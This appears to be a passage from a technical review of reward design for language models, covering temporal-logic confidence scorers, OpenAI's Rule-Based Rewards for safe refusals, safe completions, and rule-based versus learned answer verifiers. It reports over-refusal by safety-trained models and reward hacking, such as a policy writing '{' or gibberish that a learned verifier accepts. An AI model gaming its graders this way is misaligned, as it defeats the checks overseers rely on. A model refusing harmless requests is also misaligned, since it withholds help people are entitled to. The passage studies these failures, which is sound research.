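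The scorer turns each formula's robustness ρ into a probability σ(αρ + β), where α and β are learned. With α = 10 and β = 0, the example's robustness of −0.1 would become about 0.27. The scorer then uses a weighted combination of all the results to estimate the probability that the response is correct. Matching a pattern of failure lowers this estimate.

The best thresholds varied considerably from question to question, so Mao and colleagues added a hypernetwork, a neural network that sets the parameters of another model. It takes the question and the confidence sequence as input and outputs the thresholds, time windows, α and β, while the structure of the formulas stays fixed. An expert could read the resulting rules, but no expert wrote them. The hypernetwork also makes the score harder to audit, because a reader can see that confidence fell below the threshold at step three, for example,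 but not why the threshold was 0.6 for this question and 0.4 for another.

The study trains only this scorer, and the language model's weights never change. "Differentiable" here refers to the scorer's own parameters.

The failure patterns from the search resembled one another across tasks more than the success patterns did. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of formulas, the average similarity was 0.74 to 0.81 for failure and 0.47 to 0.55 for success, depending on the model. Mao and colleagues conclude that failures look alike while successes depend on the task. However, three of the four failure patterns they list as typical are negations of success patterns. For example, "at some point below the threshold" is the negation of "always above it". Fitting a formula to detect correct answers is equivalent to fitting its negation to detect wrong ones, so the asymmetry may come partly from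 the templates that the search started with.

### How well the scores predict correctness

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B on four sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions: SciQ (science), CLadder (causal reasoning), mathematics from the Chinese college entrance exam, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mix of difficult tasks. The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of answers with similar confidence. A score of 0 is perfect.

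A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The table compares the STL scorer with the best baseline in each case. The baselines were average token probability, SAR (which gives more weight to relevant tokens), the model's evaluation of its own answer, agreement among several sampled answers (self-consistency), and InternalInspector, a learned estimator that reads the model's internal states.

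| Model and data | ECE, STL | ECE, best baseline | AUROC, STL | AUROC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SciQ | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.521 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, CLadder | 0.035 | 0.200 | 0.735 | 0.726 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| Qwen, BBH | 0.052 | 0.197 | 0.650 | 0.595 |
| Gemma, SciQ | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.581 | 0.768 |
| Gemma, CLadder | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
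| Gemma, mathematics | 0.131 | 0.060 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Gemma, BBH | 0.039 | 0.186 | 0.661 | 0.675 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.557 | 0.628 |
| Llama, CLadder | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.103 | 0.292 | 0.569 | 0.585 |
| Llama, BBH | 0.012 | 0.242 | 0.586 | 0.715 |

The STL scorer had the lowest calibration error in eight of the twelve cases, often by a wide margin, but the highest AUROC in only three. A scorer can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, for example, a scorer that always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same score. The results for Llama on CLadder are close to this, with an ECE of 0.009 and an AUROC of 0.519.

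Against InternalInspector alone, the STL scorer had the lower calibration error in ten cases and the higher AUROC in nine. But four of InternalInspector's calibration results cannot be right, which weakens this comparison with a learned estimator. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0), cannot be smaller than the square of the ECE. Yet for Gemma on BBH, the paper gives InternalInspector a Brier score of 0.001 and an ECE of 0.995, whose square is about 0.99.

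The STL scorer also learned from labeled answers to the same kind of question, while token probability, self-evaluation and self-consistency did not. The 2025 study included a fairer control, histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of answers that had similar confidence. Binning cut the ECE of self-evaluated confidence from 0.692 to 0.095. The best temporal rule reached 0.076, but its advantage over binning is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over raw self-evaluated confidence therefore came from using labels rather than from temporal logic.

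### Robustness as a reward in control tasks

Researchers in robotics have gone further and used robustness to train agents. The main difficulty is that the score depends on the whole history. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, point out that a formula covering a whole episode gives little information about success while the episode is still running. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, addressed this by splitting formulas into timed subgoals with a reward at each stage. This raised success rates in robot simulations by an average of 31.6% over the best alternative.

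Another solution is a *reward machine*, a small state machine that records progress on a task ("has the key", "has opened the door") and determines the reward from that record. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds such machines from STL formulas and tests them in five simulated control environments. The agent had to move past +3, then past −3, return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit, and always stay between −6 and +6. The comparison agents received the robustness score as a reward at every step and used either a window of past observations or a recurrent network as memory.

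Without a time limit, agents using the reward machines satisfied the rule more often than the other agents in every environment except one, where the others were competitive. With the time limit, the other agents did much worse, while those using the reward machines reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. Bozkurt and colleagues also tried a pass-or-fail version of their machine. Agents using it satisfied the rules about as often as those using the graded version, but usually by smaller margins. In these tasks, tracking progress mattered more for obeying the rule than having a graded score.

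Reward machines can still reinforce the wrong behavior. In one task, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues gave a cart 1 point per step for balancing its pole, 2 per step after it visited region A, and 10 per step while it was in region B. Some agents visited A and then stayed nearby, collecting 2 points per step for about 800 in total. The researchers wrote an STL formula describing this behavior and ended the episode whenever it occurred. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points.

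### What would have to hold for text

A language model produces the confidence values being scored, whereas a cart's controller cannot change how the simulator measures the cart's position. Training on "always at least 0.5" could therefore make the model more confident in the same mistakes. The model could also pad a weak step with predictable filler. If the step has ten tokens averaging 0.4, adding ten filler tokens at 0.95 raises the average to 0.675, and the step passes. The control results would carry over only if the signal came from something the policy cannot easily influence, such as a log of tool calls or an independent check of each step, and if the boundaries between steps were fixed.

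The training method would also have to use the information about steps. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so it would discard the information that, for example, only step three broke the rule. A well-calibrated score can still be a poor reward. If every answer to a question gets the same score of 0.6, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if that score is well calibrated.

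Some researchers have trained language models on temporal rules by counting satisfied rules instead of measuring margins. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), an early example, converts a model's output into a controller for an autonomous system and uses the number of rules the controller satisfies as feedback. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) apply rules such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" to an agent's log of tool calls, and score the log by the weighted share of rules it satisfies.

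After Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO on synthetic arithmetic tools, its average compliance score on 39 tasks whose patterns were absent from training rose from 0.628 to 0.803, and its share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. These gains cannot all be attributed to the temporal rules, because the compliance score made up only half of the reward. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to a reference sequence of calls.

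Elkoussy and Perez also found a loophole in a rule they used only for evaluation. It required every name, file path and number in an answer to have appeared in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes automatically. When they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the two larger models passed more often, but mostly by refusing. Training on the same rule would reward a model for declining to answer.

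## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards for safe refusals

Safety training can easily produce a model that refuses too much, because a model that refuses every request never breaks a rule against harmful content. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (RBRs) penalize both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. They give high scores for declining dangerous requests briefly and politely, and for answering harmless ones. The score is differentiable only with respect to the weights of the rules.

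OpenAI first used such rewards for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that after ordinary preference training, OpenAI's models could still give advice on committing crimes and could also refuse innocent requests. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 declined to help with "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 grade answers during training. It used a human-written multiple-choice rubric to classify each answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, disallowed content, or a safe answer that was not a refusal. OpenAI then rewarded the model being trained for refusing harmful prompts and for answering prompts known to be safe. The released GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the two models differed in many other ways, so this figure does not isolate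 the effect of the reward.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced the single multiple-choice question with a list of yes-or-no questions in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had observed that language models judge a specific point, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

### From a written policy to a number

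The method starts from a content policy and a behavior policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy assigns each category one of three kinds of response. In a hard refusal, the model apologizes briefly and states that it cannot help. In a soft refusal, which is for users who talk about harming themselves, the model acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. All other requests should get a normal answer, even if they mention harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful post.

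The researchers broke these policies into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. One states that the answer contains a short apology, another that it criticizes the user's values, and another that it contains disallowed content. The same proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the type of refusal required. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but doing so is a fault in a hard refusal.

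A second language model, the grader, scores each proposition. Its prompt contains a description of the policy, a few examples and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The probabilities of those two tokens give a number between 0 and 1, as in Calanzone and colleagues' experiments with semantic loss. The grader had no safety training, because a model without it labeled disallowed content more precisely.

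The rule score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Training adds it to the score from an ordinary learned reward model for helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w_1 φ_1 + w_2 φ_2 + … + w_N φ_N.

Here φ_i is the probability of proposition i, and w_i is its weight. Each kind of response has its own set of weights. The sum also includes five features that the researchers compute by multiplying proposition probabilities, which brings each sum to between 18 and 23 features. One of the five estimates the probability that the answer is ideal, meaning it has every required trait and no faults. Products are useful because a plain sum cannot express that an apology is worth little in an answer that also explains how to build a bomb.

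### Fitting the weights

The researchers needed answers with a known ranking to fit the weights, so they prompted a model to write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, the four answers were an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and an answer containing the disallowed material. The policy determines the ranking, so nobody had to rank the answers by hand. The grader and other automatic filters checked that each answer had the intended traits.

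The total reward should reproduce this ranking. For each pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

The loss is zero once a leads by at least 1. Until then, it equals the amount by which the lead falls short. (The usual loss for the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, keeps falling slightly however large the gap becomes.)

A simplified example score has three features, with invented weights of 1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content.

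| Answer | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Helpfulness reward | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.815 | 1.015 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.3 | −0.460 | −0.160 |
| Disallowed answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.0 | −2.935 | −1.935 |

The ideal refusal's rule score, for example, is 0.95 − 1.5 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.815. The helpfulness model alone would rank the three answers in reverse order, because it gives the highest score to the one that does what the user asked. With the rule score added, the ideal refusal leads the judgmental one by 1.175, and the judgmental refusal leads the disallowed answer by 1.775. Every gap is larger than 1, so the loss is zero.

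Gradient descent finds such weights from the differences between answers. When a pair falls short of the margin, the derivative of its loss with respect to w_i is φ_i(b) − φ_i(a). The two refusals differ only in the judgmental feature, by 0.85, so this pair lowers only that weight. The helpfulness model scores the judgmental refusal 0.1 higher, so the rule score must favor the other refusal by 1.1 to meet the margin. The judgmental weight must therefore be −1.1 / 0.85 ≈ −1.29 or lower.

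Mu and colleagues also penalized large weights, as strongly as they could without increasing ranking errors on held-out answers. This keeps the rule score no stronger than necessary. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the helpfulness model can then still influence other qualities, such as writing style. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The language model then trains on the total reward with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method older than GRPO.

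### How accurate the grader was

The rule score needed human labels only for the grader. The researchers labeled 518 answers, proposition by proposition, and rewrote the grader's prompts until its verdicts matched the labels well. Average accuracy rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest model to 68% and 75% for the next two and 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. The 94% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the prompts against the same set of answers.

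Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare faults. On threatening language, the smallest grader scored 2.9%, which is what it would get by always answering yes if 2.9% of the answers contained threats. In that case, always answering no would score about 97%, only about 2.5 points below the largest grader's 99.6%. The largest grader's lowest accuracy was 83%, on whether an answer fully complied with the request.

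A poor grader can still produce a usable ranking, because the weights adapt to its errors. For example, if a grader consistently gives the opposite of the right answer, the fitted weight can take the opposite sign. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons for hard refusals, but in 33% for prompts the model should answer. The largest grader reduced these rates to 0.3% and 1.5%. Models trained with smaller graders also refused more harmless requests.

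### Comparison with human-labeled safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model, all trained on the same human preferences about helpfulness. The first had no safety training. The second used a learned reward model that was also trained on safety ratings, for which experienced annotators collected four answers to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The third used RBRs.

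Members of the research team then judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Separately, three automatic tools evaluated answers to 790 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The researchers had selected these prompts with a moderation model, which detects unsafe text. The WildChat columns show the percentage of answers that each tool classified as safe.

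| Safety training | Not unsafe (human judges) | Not over-refusing (human judges) | F1 | WildChat, RBR propositions | WildChat, moderation model | WildChat, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Human-labeled data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| RBRs | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.2 |

The human judges found no unsafe answers from the model trained on human-labeled data, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The RBR model refused 3% and gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time. F1, here the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table, is 97.1 for the RBR model and 91.7 for the model trained on human-labeled data. However, F1 gives needless refusals and dangerous answers equal weight, so a developer who considers dangerous answers much worse might prefer the model trained on human-labeled data.

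The model without safety training reached an F1 of 95.8, also ahead of the model trained on human safety data. The RBR model beat the model without safety training by 1.3 points, but the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could be due to chance. The test was also easy for a model with no safety training, because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal.

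WildChat is more informative about safety because all its prompts had been flagged as unsafe. RBRs clearly helped there, but human-labeled data helped more. According to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, 4.8% of the RBR model's answers were unsafe, about four times the 1.2% for the model trained on human-labeled data. Mislabeled training prompts may explain part of this difference. RBR training used automatic labels to decide which prompts the model should answer, and human labelers disagreed with 15% of those decisions, so the reward may have encouraged the model to answer some requests that a person would have refused.

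Mu and colleagues used the same propositions and the same grader size for training and for much of the automated evaluation, which they acknowledge could produce correlated errors. They evaluated on new prompts, left out the fitted weights, and added the human judges and Llama Guard as checks. These checks give little evidence that the automated scores overstated RBRs' performance. On the internal prompts, the automated F1 was 94.4 for RBRs and 91.1 for human-labeled data, a smaller gap than the human judges found. The three tools' safety scores for the RBR model on WildChat were also within a point of each other.

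The weakness of the human-labeled data may have been partly avoidable. The first model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on many more good refusals than bad ones. The researchers added refusals as bad examples and trained again, which produced the model in the table. A better balance might have reduced over-refusal further. The gap between this model and the RBR model was also smaller on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a Python process". The model trained on human-labeled data avoided refusing these questions 95.5% of the time, and the RBR model 99.5%.

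Mu and colleagues argue that RBRs avoid this problem because they don't turn instructions into comparison data. If the model refuses a harmless request during training, the rule score penalizes it directly.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Experiments on a smaller model separate the effects of the imitation examples and the rule score. The researchers also used the ideal answers from the synthetic data as examples for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. In the automated evaluation, F1 was 89.9 without safety training, 92.3 with these examples alone, and 94.1 with both the examples and the rule score. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the examples, although the standard errors are about one point. These errors also understate the uncertainty, because the researchers averaged over five checkpoints near the end of training, which does not show how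 much the results would vary if the whole training were repeated.

The rule score had a clearer effect on style. Without the score, none of the smaller model's hard refusals were in the ideal style, even after the model had imitated the examples. With it, 76.7% were, compared with 93.8% for the model trained on human-labeled data.

RBRs needed far fewer safety labels. When the researchers cut the human-labeled data to 518 answers, F1 fell from 85.7 to 81.5, compared with 94.1 for RBRs. They caution that different annotators labeled the two sets. The count of 518 also excludes the work of writing policies and grader prompts, and the human preferences used to train the helpfulness model.

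The rule score could also correct a biased reward model. When the researchers added it to the reward model trained on human-labeled safety data, over-refusals fell by 16% and F1 rose from 85.7 to 93.9. Adding it to a reward model trained on outdated safety data raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2.

### What an edit to the rules changes

Editing a rule changes the reward immediately, but the model's behavior changes only after more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's description of updating the rules "without the need for extensive retraining" is therefore true only of the reward.

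One of the paper's examples shows the advantage of RBRs over human-labeled data. Some annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. Correcting this in a learned reward model may require new labels. With RBRs, a developer could write a proposition such as "gives a helpline for the wrong country", label some answers to test the grader, generate example answers with this fault, refit the weights and retrain the model.

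Other edits take less work. If a policy team decides that the model should answer a category of requests it used to refuse, only the prompt labels have to change before the next training run, because the propositions and weights for normal answers already exist. But replacing the helpfulness model requires new weights even if no rule has changed, because the existing weights compensate for how the old model scores responses.

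A developer can also set the weights directly. Mu and colleagues tried evenly spaced weights from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, which caused more over-refusals than fitted weights. When they multiplied the evenly spaced weights by ten, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human-labeled data, with far fewer over-refusals.

The model's behavior also depends on the mix of training prompts, not just the rules. A larger share of prompts that call for a refusal made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The style of soft refusals was poor until the researchers raised the ratio of self-harm prompts to harmless prompts from about 1:4 to about 1:1.

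An auditor can inspect only part of the score. In the worked example, the auditor can see that judgmental language lowered the second answer's score by 1.5 × 0.90 = 1.35 points, but not why the grader gave 0.90 or why the helpfulness reward was 0.3. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the human-labeled answers and the program that fits the weights, so outsiders can at least check how the researchers interpreted each proposition.

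Mu and colleagues say their method suits behavior that people can divide into explicit, easily judged rules, and would be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay. They suggest using rules for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. They also warn that moving feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases. Their content policy was a simplified example and did not reflect OpenAI's real policies.

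### OpenAI's safety training since then

OpenAI said that it had used RBRs since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to use them in future models. Its later publications describe other uses of written rules.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of o1 and its other reasoning models of that period. OpenAI put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and had a model reason about it before answering. It then removed the policy from the prompt and trained on the resulting reasoning and answers, so that the model learned the text of the policy and how to apply it. After that, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policies. RBRs give the rules only to the grader, so the language model has to infer them from its rewards.

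OpenAI dropped the strict choice between refusing and complying for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that this choice depends too much on how a request sounds. They compared two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. The earlier model o3, which OpenAI describes as refusal-trained, answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

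The new method, called safe completions, judges the answer instead of the request. Its reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

One reward model scores safety by comparing the answer with the written policy for that type of content, and more serious violations score lower. Another scores helpfulness, and useful alternatives raise this score when a full answer would be unsafe.

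Multiplying the scores prevents a very helpful answer from making up for a serious violation. In the worked example, the disallowed answer would have won if the helpfulness model had given it 4 points instead of 1, since its total would have been 1.065. With a product, a safety score of 0 always gives a reward of 0. An answer with a mild violation can still get a higher reward than a perfectly safe but less helpful one. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 gets 0.63, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.5.

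OpenAI kept written policies, grading by models, and separate scores for safety and helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues describe a single safety score for the whole answer instead of separate propositions with fitted weights, and they mention RBRs only as related work. The new reward also reverses some of the old rules. For example, RBRs treated an offer of other useful information as a fault in a hard refusal, but the new reward encourages it.

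Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models otherwise trained alike. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Their judgments are better evidence of helpfulness than the automated scores, which favored a model trained to offer alternatives because a bare refusal received the lowest of four grades. The experiment did not compare a whole-policy safety score with separate propositions, so it does not show which makes the better reward.

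Safe completions were still part of OpenAI's safety work in 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures model safety mainly by the share of responses and actions that the safety policies do not disallow. OpenAI also reports that Astra adds fewer "unnecessarily judgmental caveats" than earlier models, so it still checks for one of the faults on the 2024 list. Astra's training includes many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, again has a section on safe completions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning but does not describe them, so it is unclear whether the graders still score separate propositions.

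## Hand-written answer checkers against learned verifiers in mathematics

Developers can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem in two ways. A hand-written checker uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer. A learned verifier is a language model that judges whether the two answers match. Because both do the same job, researchers can swap one for the other and see which trains the better model. Both return 1 or 0, and researchers do not differentiate either of them.

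The best-known hand-written reward is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For accuracy, a program compares the reference answer with the model's final answer, which must appear in a fixed place, such as a box. For format, the model must write its reasoning between two designated tags. Neither reward scores the reasoning itself. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, on these rewards alone, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

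DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this training because it had seen language models exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. But DeepSeek trained the final R1 with learned reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

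R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek fixed this with another rule, which rewarded a higher share of words in the target language. The rule made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

### What the rules miss

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable answer checkers are. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected two answers per problem from models of different strengths. GPT-4o then labeled whether each of the 8,000 answers matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators with an F1 of 0.98.

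The researchers ran three popular checkers on one strong model's answers. The VERL checker mostly compares strings of text, while the Qwen-Math and Hugging Face checkers also interpret formulas. All three had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly correct. Their recall was lower, as the table shows. The table's last column comes from a separate test on general science questions.

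| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues stress an average recall of 86%, but only the simplest of the three checkers scored that low. The other two rejected about half as many correct answers. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the most difficult of the four math sets, and they did much worse on science than on math.

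Hand-written checkers rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". Their recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that the problems only strong models can solve tend to have answers that the rules misjudge. The checkers therefore reject more correct answers on the problems where the model still has something to learn.

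Many of these errors come from details of the software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and in one configuration spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The audit also found a rule that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. Programmers can fix mistakes like this in the code once an auditor finds them.

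### Adding a learned verifier

A simple remedy is to have a language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject, as in the hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues built. On DeepScaleR, combining the Hugging Face checker with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model without special training as a verifier, raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986.

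They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, changing only the verifier. They also tried two verifiers fine-tuned for the task, the publicly available general-verifier and one of their own. Each learned verifier was the second stage of a hybrid. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rules only | With the untuned model | With general-verifier | With their own fine-tuned verifier |
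|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | – | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The hybrid with the untuned model scored 2.3 points higher than the rules and took 25.7% more training time. A gap this small could be due to chance, but general-verifier also outscored the rules on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on science, where the rules had missed more than half of the correct answers. The gap on DeepScaleR remained after further training.

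The researchers' own verifier did worse in training although it had done better in static tests. On answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning had raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But after about 450 training iterations on DeepScaleR, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, an independent judge, fell. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The table understates the damage because it shows the best checkpoint of each run, and the DeepScaleR run collapsed after that point.

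Applying the rules first does not prevent this. The rules reject "{", but the hybrid then passes it to the learned verifier, and an answer earns the reward if either one accepts it.

Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of trick answers. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer fooled one small mathematics model 77.9% of the time. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but not always. Two versions of xVerify were the most resistant. In the tests that the paper highlights, no kind of trick fooled either version more than 1.1% of the time. xVerify is a *discriminative* verifier, which gives its verdict directly. A *generative* verifier writes out its reasoning first, and a trick answer can mislead that reasoning.

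Huang and colleagues then trained a model with the larger xVerify as the second stage. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best of the earlier runs on the same data. This is good evidence for that verifier but weaker evidence for discriminative verifiers in general, because the xVerify model had twice as many parameters as the hacked verifier and was trained on different data.

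The trick answers only roughly predicted the outcome of training, so developers have to watch training itself to know whether a verifier is safe to train on. Single symbols fooled the untuned model 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never learned to exploit this weakness. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the trick and that a stronger one might. Fine-tuning reduced the rate at which their own verifier accepted gibberish in these tests from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy still ended up writing gibberish.

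### Answers that are matrices, sets and equations

Rules do even worse when the answer is a complicated expression. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set of 248,748 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics, each with an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function as its answer. The paper reports that math-verify, the Hugging Face checker used in Huang and colleagues' training runs, failed to match −4ni with −4in when the two answers also formatted the letter i differently.

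Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using three verifiers on two datasets. The strongest verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, is a general-purpose model. The scores are averages over benchmarks with several types of answer, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.31 before training.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR (mostly short answers) | Trained on mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
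| general-verifier (fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (prompted) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

For short answers, the choice of verifier changed the score by less than two points. For mathematical objects, using the strong model as the verifier raised the score by 18.49 points from its starting value, while using the rules raised it by only 2.99.

Training with general-verifier lowered the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.5% to 0.42%, although the verifier had helped in all three of Huang and colleagues' comparisons. A drop this large looks like reward hacking, and general-verifier was vulnerable to it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding an explanation to a wrong answer fooled the verifier 28.5% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage.

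GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it also wrote the problems and their reference answers. It produced eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the majority answer if at least five agreed. The reward therefore measured agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied both the reference answers and the grades. But the model learned more than how to agree with its grader, because training also improved its results on benchmarks with independent answer keys. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.5% to 22.71%.

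Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the verifiers' verdicts with human judgments, using only cases where math-verify had disagreed with OpenAI's model o3. Math-verify agreed with people 5.95% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 95.24%. Because of how the cases were selected, math-verify's score is a poor measure of its usual accuracy. Each verdict was yes or no, so o3 agreed with people whenever math-verify did not, which was 94.05% of the time.

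The test shows that rules can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. Of the 93 answers in the test that math-verify had accepted and o3 had rejected, people agreed with o3 on 88. The near-perfect precision on ordinary mathematics answers may therefore not hold for complicated expressions, but the test contains only disagreements, so it cannot measure how often such errors occur.

### One group of eight answers

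False rejections and false acceptances affect training differently. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the problem whose solution is π/4. One is π/4, one is 45°, one is just "{", and five are ordinary wrong answers. The table shows the GRPO advantages under a perfect checker, a strict one that rejects 45°, and a lenient one that accepts "{".

| Answer | Perfect checker | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
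|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| 45° | +1.73 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| { | −0.58 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Each of the five others | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

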